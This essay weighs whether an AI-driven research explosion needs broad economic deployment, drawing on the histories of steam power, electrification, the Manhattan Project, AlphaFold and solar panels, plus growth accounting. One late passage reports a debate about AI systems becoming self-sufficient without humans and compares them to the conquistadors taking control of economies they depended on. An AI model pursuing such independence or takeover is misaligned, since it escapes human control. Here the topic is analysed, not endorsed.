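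A perfect reasoner who built nothing would have saved about one year out of thirty or forty in the discovery of DNA's structure, and about the same in the discovery of the cosmic microwave background as it actually happened. But if Wilkinson was right about what a radiometer could have done in 1946, the same reasoner could have saved more than half the total time for the microwave background, so which side that case supports depends on his judgement.

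The division also understates what intelligence can do, because instruments such as the maser are products of thought too. A group of very able researchers with a workshop might have shortened the first wait as well as the second, and automated researchers would presumably be allowed to order equipment.

People can put a new tool to use very quickly when they already know what they want to measure. Rudolf Mössbauer discovered in 1958 that atomic nuclei in a crystal can absorb gamma rays over an extremely narrow range of energies. Physicists saw that this would let them test, inside a building, Einstein's prediction about gravity and light. Dicke's group started work on a test in about September 1959 and gave up by November because two other groups were already working on it. Robert Pound and Glen Rebka got a result in 1960, using a 23-metre drop in a tower at Harvard. Physicists had lacked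 a good laboratory test of the prediction for more than forty years, and the tool that made one possible came from a physics laboratory rather than from an upgrade of the economy.

Accidental discoveries are harder to fit into a narrow programme. Kellermann and colleagues list many discoveries in astronomy that people made while doing something else. American satellites monitoring for banned Soviet nuclear tests detected bursts of gamma rays from deep space. An Air Force officer at a missile-warning radar in Alaska independently noticed pulsars, rapidly spinning neutron stars, but could not publish because the work was secret. A larger and more varied economy puts more equipment in more places, so more such accidents should happen. The examples are real, though Kellermann and colleagues chose them to support their case for telescopes used to explore without a fixed hypothesis.

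This supports the efficiency version of the claim better than the necessity version. Bell Labs paid for the horn and the masers because it wanted satellite telephone calls, and astronomers got to use them at almost no cost. A closed research city would have to pay for everything itself and would miss whatever it had not thought to look for. Yet only a telephone company, some government research agencies, a nuclear programme and a handful of observatories paid for what the discovery of the cosmic microwave background depended on. The discovery did not require shops, farms or offices to adopt anything new.

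Both discoveries did depend on an industrial base that already existed. Liquid helium, microwave parts and reactor data all came from an advanced industrial country, and no one could have found the cosmic microwave background by the same route in 1850. But Patel's argument needs a stronger claim, that the next discoveries require further upgrades across the whole economy. These two did not require such upgrades. They drew on existing resources, as AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, later drew on structures that crystallographers had already solved.

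A defender of the broad view can reply that the base of 1965 came from a century of broad upgrades, and that future discoveries may need a base that nobody has built yet. That is possible, but the defender has to say what is missing, because a sponsor could fund a missing instrument, while a missing industry could take as long to grow as steam power or electricity did.

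## How long past technologies took to spread, and what held them up

Steam engines pumped water out of British mines for more than a century before they supplied as much power as the country's waterwheels. American factories probably first ran machinery on electric motors in 1883, but motors did not provide half of factory power until about 1919. If a research explosion has to wait for broad deployment, similar delays could postpone it for decades, unless AI can remove their causes.

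### Putting dates on the spread of a technology

To describe how a technology spread, a historian needs to know when it was invented, what share of its potential users had it in each later year, when productivity rose, and which complements were missing in between. The missing complements are the hardest to identify because a technology can lack several at once.

The share of users tends to follow an S-shaped curve. A few people try the technology early, most of the others follow once it has proved its worth, and the cautious ones come last. Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, a working paper from the World Intellectual Property Organization, trace this approach to Zvi Griliches, who in 1957 fitted such curves to the spread of hybrid corn in the American Midwest. The usual formula is

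Y = K / (1 + e^−(a + bt))

where Y is the share of users at time t, K is the share the technology eventually reaches, b is the speed and a fixes the date. The curve is steepest when the technology has reached half of K.

Electric motors fit the formula fairly well. In *From Shafts to Wires*, Devine (1983) reports that motors provided less than 5 per cent of American factories' capacity for driving machinery in 1899 and about 78 per cent in 1929. If K is 100 per cent, a curve through 5 and 78 has a b of about 0.14 a year. The curve reaches 50 per cent in 1920, close to when motors did, and takes 31 years to rise from 10 per cent to 90.

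Devine's figures measure the share of power, which is more informative than a count of users because a count would treat a factory with one motor the same as a factory with a hundred. But the share of power doesn't show when the technology made anyone more productive. Economists estimate that separately, and they find that the productivity gains from steam came surprisingly late.

### Steam engines that burned too much coal

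Thomas Newcomen's steam pump began operating in 1712 at a coal mine in Dudley, according to World History Encyclopedia's *The Steam Engine in the British Industrial Revolution*. The early engines burned 45 pounds of coal per horsepower-hour. Merchants and Mechanics' *The Steam Engine* (2018) explains that coal mines could burn this much because they had broken coal that nobody would buy. Operators made many small improvements, and consumption gradually fell to 30 pounds.

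Patel's claim that these engines made sense only at English coal mines is a little too strong. He was retelling an argument by the economic historian Robert Allen, who thinks cheap energy is a big part of why the Industrial Revolution began in Britain. An old count on the website of The Hopkin Thomas Project lists at most about 130 engines of the old type at work in 1775. Seventy were at coal mines, but 30 were in Cornwall, where coal was expensive, and 10 were at London waterworks. Evidently, some users needed to move water badly enough to pay for expensive fuel.

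James Watt patented a much better engine in 1769. Crafts (2003), in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, puts its consumption at 12.5 pounds. High-pressure engines needed only 5 pounds by the middle of the nineteenth century, and engines with very high pressures needed 2 pounds by the early twentieth. (Crafts's paper prints these figures per year instead of per hour, evidently by mistake, since it gives the same 30 pounds for Newcomen's engines.)

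Steam engines did not spread rapidly even as they became cheaper to run. Crafts took the figures below from earlier historians. The costs are not adjusted for inflation. They are for a textile mill in a district with cheap coal, except the 1760 cost, which is for a Newcomen engine at a mine.

| Year | Steam horsepower in Britain | Water horsepower in Britain | Annual cost of one steam horsepower |
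|---|---|---|---|
| 1760 | 5,000 | 70,000 | £33.5 |
| 1800 | 35,000 | 120,000 | £20.4 |
| 1830 | 160,000 | 160,000 | £20.4 |
| 1870 | 2,060,000 | 230,000 | £8.0 |
| 1907 (cost for 1910) | 9,659,000 | 178,000 | £4.0 |

A mill owner paid as much for steam in 1830 as in 1800, and water remained a good source of power for many purposes. Steam engines made up about 1.5 per cent of Britain's capital stock in 1830. In the United States, steam did not become the cheaper choice for manufacturers in most places until the 1850s.

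High-pressure steam engines spread slowly in large part because good boilers were lacking. High-pressure steam saves coal, but it needs a boiler that can hold it reliably. Arthur Woolf pioneered high-pressure engines in Cornwall early in the nineteenth century, because coal was expensive enough there to make the saving worthwhile. The engines did not pay in textile mills until after the invention of the Lancashire boiler in the early 1840s. Engineers then put much more effort into raising the pressure, especially after 1850, when the theory of heat explained why higher pressure helped.

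Crafts estimated how much steam added to the growth of output per worker by summing the contributions of extra engines and cheaper steam power. From 1870 to 1910, steam horsepower per worker grew by 3.9 per cent a year. Income from steam engines was 2.2 per cent of gross domestic product (GDP), so the extra engines contributed 0.022 × 3.9, or about 0.09 percentage points a year. Over the same period, the annual cost of one horsepower fell from £7.9 to £4.0 at 1900 prices. On 9.659 million horsepower, that saved £37.7 million, or 1.84 per cent of GDP. Spread over forty years, the saving added another 0.05 points a year.

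Crafts did the same for railways and added the results together. Steam contributed 0.01 percentage points a year from 1760 to 1800 and 0.02 from 1800 to 1830. Its contribution rose to 0.20 from 1830 to 1850, mostly because of railways, and to 0.38 from 1850 to 1870. So steam did little for British growth before 1830. In the published version of the paper, Crafts (2004) dates steam's greatest effect to about a hundred years after Watt's invention.

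The method leaves out benefits that nobody paid for, such as the advantages factories gained when better engines let more of them cluster together. Crafts accepts earlier historians' view that these benefits were negligible before 1850. Those historians pointed out that inventors originally developed all the major advances in textile production for other forms of power. The benefits may well have been larger after 1850, which would concentrate steam's effect even more in that later period.

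Crafts attributes much of this delay to the time people took to understand what steam could do, when science and technology were still primitive. If so, better science would have helped steam spread sooner, which is almost the reverse of the claim that research has to wait for broad deployment.

Steam engines also improved before much of the economy used them. In 1870 almost half of Britain's steam power was in mining and cotton, while farming and most services other than transport used hardly any. By then, high-pressure engines burned about a sixth as much coal as Newcomen's had for the same work. A few industries with a strong need for power were enough to pay for decades of improvement.

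### Factories that had to be rebuilt

Thomas Edison and Joseph Swan had separately produced practical light bulbs by 1880. Edison opened power stations in Manhattan and London in 1881 and was selling electricity within a year, according to the BBC's *Why didn't electricity immediately change manufacturing?* One company could therefore quickly supply the power the bulb needed to customers near its stations, but the rest of the country took much longer. The economic historian Paul David (1990) found that only about 3 per cent of American homes had electric light in 1899. It took roughly another two decades to reach half.

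Factories were a different case because they already had power. A steam engine or waterwheel turned long shafts under the ceiling, and leather belts connected the shafts to the machines. The shafts turned all day, however many machines were in use, and just turning them took between a third and three-quarters of a steam engine's power. If a shaft broke, a whole room of machines could stop.

Devine describes how manufacturers replaced this system in stages. At first they swapped the steam engine for a motor and kept the shafts and belts. One motor at a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, drove 1,200 looms. Later they gave each group of machines its own motor and a short shaft, so one department could run while the others stood idle. Finally they put a separate motor on each machine and removed the shafts.

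Lower fuel bills gave factory owners little reason to convert to electric motors. Motors that each drove a group of machines typically cut coal use by 20 to 25 per cent, but fuel was at most about 3 per cent of the cost of production, so the saving was less than 1 per cent of total cost. The larger gains came from rearranging the factory. Without overhead shafts, a manufacturer could place machines in the order of the work, run cranes above them and put up a lighter building. In 1901 F. B. Crocker, a professor at Columbia University, summarised manufacturers' reports that output had often risen by 20 or 30 per cent with the same floor space, machinery and number of workers.

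The benefits of electric motors were public knowledge by 1901, but in 1909 they still provided only a quarter of factories' capacity for driving machinery. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, attribute much of the delay to old factories that still worked, which were unprofitable to replace however much better a new plant might be. Power from outside suppliers was also expensive until about 1914 to 1917, when regional power companies' rates fell sharply. Changes in regulation had freed these companies from town governments' control, and investors then put money into them. In the 1920s conditions for investment were good, firms built new plants around the motors, and electricity's share of factory power rose from just over half to nearly 80 per cent.

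Productivity growth rose at the same time. Total factor productivity in American manufacturing had grown by less than 1 per cent a year for about three decades, then grew by more than 5 per cent a year from 1919 to 1929. Growth accelerated in 13 of the 14 main industry groups, which suggests a common cause rather than unrelated inventions in a few industries.

A change in the labour market was another common cause, alongside electricity. War and then new laws had ended mass immigration from Europe, and hourly wages after 1920 were 50 to 70 per cent higher, relative to prices, than ten years earlier. Employers now had good reason to choose their workers carefully, keep them longer and organise their work better. David and Wright think electrification and the labour market change reinforced each other.

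National figures cannot easily separate the effect of electricity from other changes, so comparisons between factories are better evidence. *Gains from factory electrification* (2025) finds that North Carolina manufacturers who electrified between 1905 and 1926 raised their productivity and output relative to those who did not. A lack of advances in electricity transmission and financial markets seems to have delayed adoption. The role of finance is easy to overlook, but a factory owner who fully understands the new technology still needs to borrow the money to install it.

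### Adoption lags in other countries

Britain and the United States were leading countries, and others often waited longer. In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, Comin and Hobijn (2010) studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries and found that countries adopted a technology an average of 45 years after its invention. An earlier version (Comin and Hobijn, 2008) has an average of 47 years and a standard deviation of 39, so the average is a poor guide to any one case. In that version, differences between technologies explain 54 per cent of the variance in the delay, and differences between countries 18 per cent.

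Records of the first use in each country are often missing, so researchers in this line of work infer the date from how use grew afterwards. Fink and colleagues give a simple form of the relation:

y = β₁ + β₂t + β₃ ln(t − τ − D)

Here y is the logarithm of the output that a country produces with the technology in year t, τ is the year of invention and D is the adoption lag. The last term rises steeply just after adoption and then flattens, so the bend in a country's curve shows how long ago the country adopted the technology. β₁ moves the whole curve up or down and reflects how heavily the country uses the technology.

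The adoption lag, D, measures the wait until a country starts to use a technology, which is much shorter than the wait for broad deployment. The American lag for electric power was close to zero because Edison opened a power station there almost at once, but factories took nearly four decades to get half their power from electric motors. However, the average lag across 166 countries may overstate the relevant wait, because it includes many poor countries and a research explosion may need broad deployment in only a few rich ones.

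Adoption lags have shortened. Fink and colleagues, who extended the data to 31 technologies in 139 countries, found an average lag of 41 years, falling from 50 years for technologies from before 1950 to 15 for those from after 2000. Part of this fall may arise because newer technologies have had less time to be adopted. A technology invented in 2005 cannot yet have a lag of 50 years, and any country that has still not adopted it would be missing from the average. This probably does not explain the whole trend, because Comin and Hobijn found lags shortening throughout the two centuries they studied, starting long before computers. In *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, Comin, Hobijn and Rovito also found that countries' use of technologies developed since 1925 had converged three times as fast as their use of older ones.

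The effects on growth have come sooner too. Crafts estimates that a major boost to productivity came about 80 years after Watt's engine and about 40 years after the first commercial power stations. Computers and telecommunications were already adding 0.68 percentage points a year to American labour productivity growth between 1974 and 1990, more than steam added to Britain's in any period. The comparison somewhat overstates the contribution of computers relative to steam, because American statisticians adjust computer prices for improvements in quality and Crafts had no quality-adjusted prices for steam engines.

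### How users and a technology improve each other

Economists developed the theory of general-purpose technologies to explain histories like these. In a 1995 passage that David and Wright quote, Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg write that such technologies open up opportunities and leave others to complete the solution. When the technology improves, research in the industries that use it becomes more productive, an effect they call "innovational complementarities". Electric motors, for example, let factory designers work on new layouts, and the gains went far beyond the savings in energy.

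Factories that bought electricity also helped make it cheaper. Edison's company encouraged factories to buy motors because they would use power during the day, when few people had their lamps on and the same stations could supply it at little extra cost. Later, power companies that served larger territories could generate more cheaply, and lower prices attracted more factories. But each side also had a reason to wait for the other, since manufacturers had little reason to rebuild until power was cheap, and power companies had difficulty making it cheap without many manufacturers to buy it.

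Electricity therefore supports the case for broad deployment better than steam does, because generation became cheaper partly as a result of electricity spreading. But customers mostly paid for bigger stations and longer lines, which a sponsor with enough money could have built ahead of demand, at a loss. This is consistent with the claim that broad deployment is efficient, but it doesn't show that it is necessary.

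### Whether AI would take as long

Some people call AI a normal technology, meaning that it will spread at roughly the speed of earlier ones. History gives them a good argument. Steam and electricity were clearly useful but spread slowly, mostly because so much around them had to change. A hospital or insurer that adopts AI would also have to replace procedures and equipment that work tolerably well. Jobs are also harder to automate than they look. Erdil told Patel that people think of travel agents as booking flights and hotels, but most of the job is other work, which an AI that books flights would leave undone.

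Factory owners could easily adopt electricity by replacing the steam engine with a motor and keeping the shafts, but they gained little until they changed the factory. AI software is also easy to adopt, because firms already have computers and network connections, and a developer can offer a new system to all of them at once. But an office that gives its staff an AI assistant and keeps all its old procedures may also gain little until it changes them.

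The stronger reply is that AI workers could do the adapting themselves. Electric motors could not do this, and people took decades to work out how to redesign factories around them. Patel points out that a new AI employee could read all of a company's documents and code within minutes, so expanding a company with AI workers would take much less effort than expanding a department of people. AI workers could also plan the reorganisation, write the new procedures and train the remaining staff.

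How much time AI workers would save depends on the cause of the delay. They could plausibly have shortened the search for a good boiler, or the sixteen years from 1885, when the first reliable motors of more than one horsepower appeared, to Crocker's summary of what manufacturers had gained from them. They would have found it harder to persuade an owner to scrap a profitable factory, or a town government to give up control of its power supply.

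New firms can avoid the problem of old buildings. In 1897 the Keating Wheel Company built a factory in Connecticut with six wings at right angles to the main building, a layout that would have been very awkward to drive with belts and shafts. Companies that design their work around AI from the start could likewise overtake older competitors without waiting for them to change. But although factories like Keating's existed in the 1890s, manufacturing productivity as a whole did not surge until the 1920s. A forty-year delay seems too long for work that people do entirely on computers, but it is more plausible where somebody has to replace buildings and machines or get a regulator's permission.

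### What a slow spread would hold up

Even if AI took forty years to reach most industries, this would mainly delay economic effects such as higher output and changes in wages. It would delay research only where research depends on something that widespread use provides. Textile inventors did not need steam power to be widespread, because they developed their machines for other sources of power. A biologist who needs cheap automated laboratories, however, might have to wait for other industries to create demand for them. For research on AI itself, the relevant adopters are the AI companies, which can use AI in their own work before it reaches haulage or farming.

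Makers of a technology can be very early users of it. Devine thinks the first large-scale use of electric motors to drive separate groups of machines was probably at General Electric's own plant in Schenectady, New York. By the early 1890s the company had 43 motors there, totaling 1,775 horsepower, in perhaps 40 workshops. This was more than 25 years before motors supplied half the power in American factories. The motors gave General Electric a more efficient plant and, no doubt, a useful example for its salesmen. But they could not design better motors, so using them did not start a continuing cycle of improvement.

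## Looking for counterexamples: advances made by concentrated projects and by reasoning ahead of industry

Steam and electricity spread only as fast as thousands of owners separately decided to adopt them. A single sponsor with a clear goal might move much faster, and one clear counterexample would refute the claim that broad deployment is strictly necessary. The search needs some care because almost any example can seem to support either side.

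Every discovery in an industrial society has industrial antecedents. Anyone who made one in 1950 bought glass, wire and electricity from industry, whether the discovery had been waiting for the whole economy to advance or only for someone to think of it. Bayes's rule makes the problem precise. Evidence E changes the odds between two explanations by the ratio

P(E | broad upgrades were the bottleneck) / P(E | something else was)

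If E is only the fact that the discoverers used industrial goods, both probabilities are close to 1. Their ratio is therefore about 1, and the odds barely change, even with many more examples of the same kind.

People can also pick examples that suit their argument. In *2027 Intelligence Explosion*, Patel interviewed Kokotajlo and the blogger Scott Alexander about AI 2027, their scenario of a research explosion. Patel thought Newcomen and Watt had just been tinkering, and that nobody had invented the steam engine by drawing up a clear roadmap and working backwards from it. Kokotajlo accused him of cherry-picking and pointed to small AI companies with a clear aim that had overtaken larger ones with more researchers and computing power. If lucky accidents drove most progress, he argued, the companies that ran the most experiments should be winning.

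Kokotajlo's examples have the same weakness, since they leave out the small companies that had a clear aim and failed. Alexander gave a better reply, which was that lucky discoveries usually come from very capable people who have worked on something related for years, so a long list of them would not show that intelligence was unimportant.

A hand-picked example can still refute the claim that broad deployment is necessary, though it can't establish it. The example would have to be an advance that one sponsor obtained well ahead of the surrounding industry, while most industries neither used it nor changed to supply it. A project can count even if it took something from the economy, because every project does.

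### A missing industry built to order

The Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, is the obvious candidate. By the usual accounts, the army took charge in 1942 and tested a bomb in July 1945. The project cost about two billion dollars, around 1 per cent of what the United States produced in one wartime year, and employed more than 100,000 people at its peak. Physicists had discovered nuclear fission only at the end of 1938, and no industry sold plutonium or highly enriched uranium, so the government paid companies to build plants that made both.

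One customer had a new nuclear industry built within about three years, and farms, shops and offices did not have to adopt anything nuclear first. A missing industry is the most serious obstacle that defenders of broad upgrades can cite. This case refutes the claim that technological advances always require broad deployment first, though it doesn't settle the matter for AI research.

The project still relied heavily on existing industry, including chemical companies, machine shops and large supplies of electricity that a sponsor with the same money could not have bought in 1850. It was also wasteful by ordinary standards. Nobody knew which way of making bomb material would work best, so the government paid for several at once. This fits the efficiency version of the claim.

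Patel asked Erdil and Besiroglu whether a country had ever needed to raise production of something vital while a key input was unavailable. The Manhattan Project is a partial example. Copper was scarce, so engineers wound large electromagnets with silver borrowed from the Treasury. This is consistent with Erdil's reply that one material can often replace another. But the project did not try to do without labour, which Erdil thought was much harder to replace. Its physicists would have achieved little without the tens of thousands of people who built and ran the plants.

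Crash programmes that fail are less famous than those that succeed. Governments have funded fusion power research since the 1950s without getting a commercial power station, so money and a definite target are not always enough.

Alexander's example was the conversion of American car factories to make bombers in the Second World War, the fastest conversion his team could find. It took about three years from the decision until the factories were producing a bomber an hour, even though, by his account, the process was full of mistakes. Builders sometimes put up a giant factory in a remote area and housing for its workers at the same time. The conversion is weaker evidence for a narrow route than the atomic bomb is, because the government redirected a large industry that ordinary car buyers had already paid for.

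### Penicillin and AlphaFold

Penicillin depended on a less obvious part of the economy, industrial fermentation. On the standard account, Alexander Fleming noticed the mould's effect on bacteria in 1928, and a small team at Oxford purified the drug and showed around 1940 that it worked in animals. The team could grow only tiny amounts, in shallow vessels. American companies and a government laboratory then adapted the deep tanks that manufacturers already used for other fermented products, and fed the mould on a by-product of corn milling. By 1944 they were making enough for the Allied armies.

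Nobody would have developed corn milling to make an antibiotic, so a closed research city might well have lacked both the by-product and the people who knew about fermentation. This is an advantage of a varied economy, but the by-product and the expertise already existed, and the companies only had to adapt them. The longest delay was the decade or so after Fleming's discovery when few people pursued it, and more researchers might have shortened that delay.

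Google DeepMind's AlphaFold is closer to what people imagine automated researchers doing. In 2020, a small team at one company used it to predict protein shapes, and the predictions often rivalled laboratory measurements. The system had learned from well over 100,000 protein structures in a public database, which crystallographers and other scientists had worked out over about fifty years, mostly with public money.

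AlphaFold is a good example of a concentrated team advancing ahead of industry, without waiting for AI to spread through the economy. But the work required a large stock of measurements in a consistent format, and many fields have nothing comparable. A sponsor who wanted the same success elsewhere might first have to pay for years of laboratory work. AlphaFold is therefore poor evidence of how fast such a team could go without the data.

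### Calculations that came before the hardware

Reasoning alone can also run ahead of industry. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) gives two examples from spaceflight. In 1903 Konstantin Tsiolkovsky argued that rockets could reach the speeds needed for space travel. His equation is

Δv = u ln(m₀/m₁)

where Δv is the speed the rocket gains, u is the speed of its exhaust, and m₀ and m₁ are its mass before and after burning the fuel. Escaping the earth takes about 11.2 kilometres a second. With an exhaust speed of 4 kilometres a second, which good liquid fuels can reach, a full rocket must weigh about 16 times as much as an empty one, ignoring air resistance and the pull of gravity during the burn. At 2 kilometres a second the ratio is about 270. Tsiolkovsky could therefore conclude, without building anything, that liquid hydrogen and oxygen would work and that gunpowder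 would not.

By Epoch AI's count, a rocket first rose more than 100 kilometres 41 years after Tsiolkovsky's argument. It was a German V-2, a wartime missile, and it fell back to earth. The first satellite went up in 1957, 54 years after the argument.

Epoch AI's other example is Arthur C. Clarke, who proposed relaying radio, television and telephone signals through three satellites that stay in fixed positions above the equator. He was about 19 years early. A satellite stays above one spot if it circles the earth once a day, and the required distance from the earth's centre follows from Newton's laws:

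r = (GMT²/4π²)^(1/3)

Here G is the gravitational constant, M is the Earth's mass and T is one day. The answer is about 42,000 kilometres, and anyone could have calculated it long before there were rockets.

Both men found a workable design decades ahead of industry, though thinking alone did not get either of them the hardware any sooner. But the time they waited does not show how long the hardware had to take, because for much of that time few people with money were trying to build it. The V-2 came from a concentrated military programme.

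The examples also come from a part of physics where a few known laws settle most of the question. Erdil told Patel that the real world contains an enormous amount of detail that people have to observe because they cannot deduce it. Edison's lamp, for example, relied on the simple idea that a hot object glows, but Edison spent a great deal of time testing filaments to find one that lasted and gave enough light for the heat it wasted.

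Epoch AI admits that it selected its examples and that the record might look much worse with failed attempts included. It wants more exploratory engineering, which means working out a detailed, plausible route to a technology that nobody can build yet. For example, Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg started from a 1980s design for a self-copying space probe and argued that humanity could, within decades, launch a project to settle the whole reachable universe.

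Epoch AI proposes adding explicit assumptions about AI. A researcher would choose one technology, specify how many AI workers there are, how fast they think and what machinery they control, and then estimate how long they would take to develop it. Epoch AI thinks automating AI research could quite plausibly make AI much better very quickly, but that almost nobody has worked out how hard the promised inventions would be. Such studies would also help with the dispute over broad deployment, because researchers would have to name the missing inputs.

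### What made solar panels cheap

Erdil and Besiroglu used solar panels to show that invention and production go together. Erdil attributed the panels' improvement over the past few decades to learning curves, which relate a product's cost to the total amount ever produced. The cost of solar modules has fallen by about 20 per cent with each doubling of cumulative capacity. But a learning curve is only a correlation. Production may have lowered costs, lower costs may have increased sales, or research may have done both.

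Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik (2018), in *Evaluating the causes of cost reduction in photovoltaic modules*, tried to separate the causes. They started with an engineering formula, which in words is

cost per watt = (silicon + other materials + factory costs) / (watts per wafer × share of output that works)

The costs in the brackets are per wafer, the thin slice of silicon in each cell. They then calculated how much each variable contributed to the fall. For the efficiency of the panels, the contribution over a period is roughly

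average cost × ln(later efficiency / earlier efficiency)

Between 1980 and 2001, efficiency rose from 8 to 13 per cent and the cost of a module fell by about $25 a watt, from $29.07 to $4.08. Better efficiency accounted for about $6 of that fall, which is the appropriate average cost of about $12.30 multiplied by ln(13/8), or 0.49.

Kavlak and colleagues assigned each improvement to a broader cause. They counted an improvement as research and development if it needed a laboratory or an experimental production line, and as learning by doing only if it was a small improvement that came from repeating routine manufacturing. By these definitions, research and development accounted for 59 per cent of the fall from 1980 to 2012, economies of scale for 22 per cent and learning by doing for 7 per cent.

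These figures count against learning by doing in the narrow sense. The assignments involve judgement, and some of the savings in silicon and the gains from larger wafers may have come from the factory floor. Even if all of these did, learning by doing would account for only about 32 per cent.

The figures weaken Besiroglu's broader claim about an interplay of ideas and production less. Panels started out so expensive that almost nine-tenths of the fall in dollars came before 2001, so the earlier period dominates the overall split. From 2001 to 2012 the cost fell by a further 74 per cent, to $1.08, and larger factories accounted for 36 per cent of that fall. Erdil was talking about the past twenty or thirty years, when production mattered more than the overall split suggests.

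Customers also paid for much of the research. Kavlak and colleagues estimate that policies to increase demand for solar power, such as guaranteed prices for the electricity, accounted for about 60 per cent of the whole decline, assuming that private companies produced half the benefit of research. If private research had achieved nothing, these policies would still account for roughly a third, through scale and learning by doing.

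Solar panels therefore support the view that production and sales help technology improve. They give less support to the view that the whole economy has to take part, because one industry and its subsidised customers produced most of the improvement. Kavlak and colleagues estimate that developments outside the solar industry contributed no more than about 23 per cent, though they call this a rough estimate.

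The 2018 estimate of other industries' contribution may be too low, because it counted gains in efficiency as the solar industry's own. *Nature of innovations affecting photovoltaic system costs* (Kavlak, Klemun and colleagues, 2025) lists 81 innovations since 1970 and traces many of them to semiconductors, electronics, metallurgy and petroleum. One is a method of pulling a single large crystal out of molten silicon, which came from the semiconductor industry and made solar cells more efficient. MIT's *Surprisingly diverse innovations led to dramatically cheaper solar panels* (2025) describes advances across many industries as pivotal, but Kavlak, Klemun and colleagues warn that their data cannot show how much these borrowings mattered.

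Green (2019), in *How Did Solar Cells Get So Cheap?*, makes a different objection to the original split, which is that it overlooks chance interactions between people and events. Without these, he argues, solar power would probably still be expensive. If he is right, a planned programme with the same budget might not have got the same result. But a lucky meeting between two solar engineers does not require a broad economy, so his objection is stronger evidence for the importance of chance than for the importance of deployment.

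### Better metals and flight

Erdil suggested that improvements in smelting in the late nineteenth century may have been a crucial reason aircraft later became popular. He said the basic idea of wings and thrust was easy, but making it work was much harder.

The Wright brothers' first aeroplane partly supports him. Its frame was mostly wood and cloth, but its engine had a cast aluminium crankcase to save weight. Aluminium was expensive until 1886, when inventors found a cheap way to extract it with electricity. Erdil's point about using worse metals and burning more fuel applies only to an aircraft that can take off. If an engine is too heavy for its power, the weight of extra fuel makes the problem worse.

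So cheap aluminium may have been necessary, or close to it, and it came from an industry that had not developed to serve aviation. But the Wright brothers, who made bicycles, could buy what they needed from a foundry without waiting for other industries to adopt aircraft. Erdil's point is stronger for all-metal aircraft built in large numbers, which needed much more aluminium.

### The iPhone in the year 1000

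Besides the iPhone in the year 1000, Patel imagined a million superintelligent systems in the 1960s, told to cure cancer. If the cure depended on a detailed computer model of a cell, they would first have to invent modern chips and work through forty years of improvements in chipmaking. Alexander replied that there might be several ways to cure cancer, and that the systems would look for the one with the fewest obstacles. Neither man could say whether an easier way exists, which is a question about biology.

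Patel then imagined a Roman emperor who knew that he needed machines to start an industrial revolution, but not what to do next. Kokotajlo liked the comparison and asked how long the job would take people who knew the general plan but lacked the practical skills. It actually took almost two thousand years, and he wondered whether they could do it in 200, or in 20. A project can still be possible when a long chain of technologies is missing, but the gap limits how much time good planning can save.

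Kokotajlo's main reply was the one about human control that Patel later relayed to Erdil and Besiroglu. In his own interview, Kokotajlo wanted to know when there would be enough automated factories for the AI systems to keep themselves running if every human died. He said he would be fine with tiny molecular robots taking another hundred years. His scenario has a self-sufficient robot economy about a year after superintelligence, whereas Patel guessed about ten years.

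This reply doesn't remove the need for a broad economy. Factories that could carry on without people would need mines, power stations, chip plants and repair shops, which cover a good deal of industry. Kokotajlo and Alexander expect AI to spread widely and to learn by doing in many laboratories and factories, but they put most of this after AI has automated its own research, and think it will happen much faster than Patel expects.

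Erdil expected AI to work within the existing economy and asked why anyone would imagine a separate one. Patel answered with the examples of the Spanish conquerors of the Americas, who depended on local labour to mine silver, and the East India Company, which depended on Indian workers. Both still took over, so needing other people's economy for supplies does not stop a group from taking control of it.

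### Using an economy or having to change it first

Planners can apply these cases to a new project by listing everything it needs but cannot buy on the day it starts, then asking whether the sponsor could have each item made before a stated deadline while everyone else carried on as usual. If the sponsor could do this for every item, the project draws on the existing economy, even if it has to build enormous plants and pay far more than an ordinary buyer would. If some item will appear only after many other people have adopted the new technology for their own reasons, the economy has to change first.

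The test needs a deadline because a sponsor with several centuries could order almost anything. Plutonium passed the test in 1942 because companies already knew how to build large chemical plants and the army could pay them to build more. A king in the year 1000 who wanted an iPhone could have commissioned some of the glass, but nobody could have taken an order for the chip, the machines that make chips, or the machines that make those machines.

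The answer can also change as a project grows. For decades, solar manufacturers used silicon wafers that the semiconductor industry had rejected (Kavlak et al., 2018). Around 2006, the solar industry's demand for purified silicon overtook the chipmakers' demand, and prices surged. Suppliers then built more capacity, and by 2012 about 90 per cent of the material went into solar cells. The solar industry had grown too large to rely on rejected wafers, but new silicon plants met its needs without an upgrade to the rest of the economy.

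## How much economic growth comes from research and development

The solar panel figures divide one product's progress between research and production, and economists try to do much the same for whole countries. Erdil and Barnett used such estimates in Epoch AI's essay on the value of research to argue that formal research accounts for only about a fifth of recent growth in American labour productivity (output per hour of work).

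### How growth accounting works

Growth accounting divides the growth of output among the things that could have caused it. A common starting point is

Y = A K^α L^(1−α)

where Y is output, K is capital, L is hours of work and A is total factor productivity. The exponent α is capital's output elasticity, the percentage by which output rises when capital rises by 1 per cent and nothing else changes. Nobody can observe it directly. Economists usually use the share of national income that goes to the owners of capital, because competitive firms should pay for each input roughly what the last unit of it adds to output.

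In growth rates, the formula becomes

growth of output per hour = growth of A + α × growth of capital per hour

Economists measure output, hours and capital, and treat the output growth that hours and capital don't explain as growth in A. Suppose output per hour grows by 1.9 per cent a year, capital per hour grows by 2.4 per cent and α is 0.4. Capital deepening then contributes 0.4 × 2.4, or about 0.95 percentage points, leaving about 0.95. American statisticians also subtract the effect of a better-educated workforce, which might reduce the remainder to 0.8.

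Besides new technology and better management, the remainder picks up the closure of badly run firms and mistakes in the data.

### The one-fifth estimate

The example is close to the real American figures. Epoch AI uses Bureau of Labor Statistics data to put growth between 1988 and 2022 at about 1.9 per cent a year for labour productivity and 0.8 per cent for total factor productivity. Capital deepening accounts for around half of the growth in labour productivity. The bureau also estimates that privately funded research contributed about 0.2 percentage points a year.

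Epoch AI takes its figure for public research from Fieldhouse and Mertens (2023), who estimate that it accounts for a quarter of American total factor productivity growth, or another 0.2 of the 0.8 points. Research as a whole therefore contributed about 0.4 points, which is half of total factor productivity growth and 21 per cent of labour productivity growth (0.4/1.9).

Because of rounding, each 0.2 could be anything from 0.15 to 0.25, so the share could be between 16 and 26 per cent. The estimate also implies that a dollar of public research adds about three times as much to growth as a dollar of private research, since public research makes up only about a quarter of research spending but contributes as much in total.

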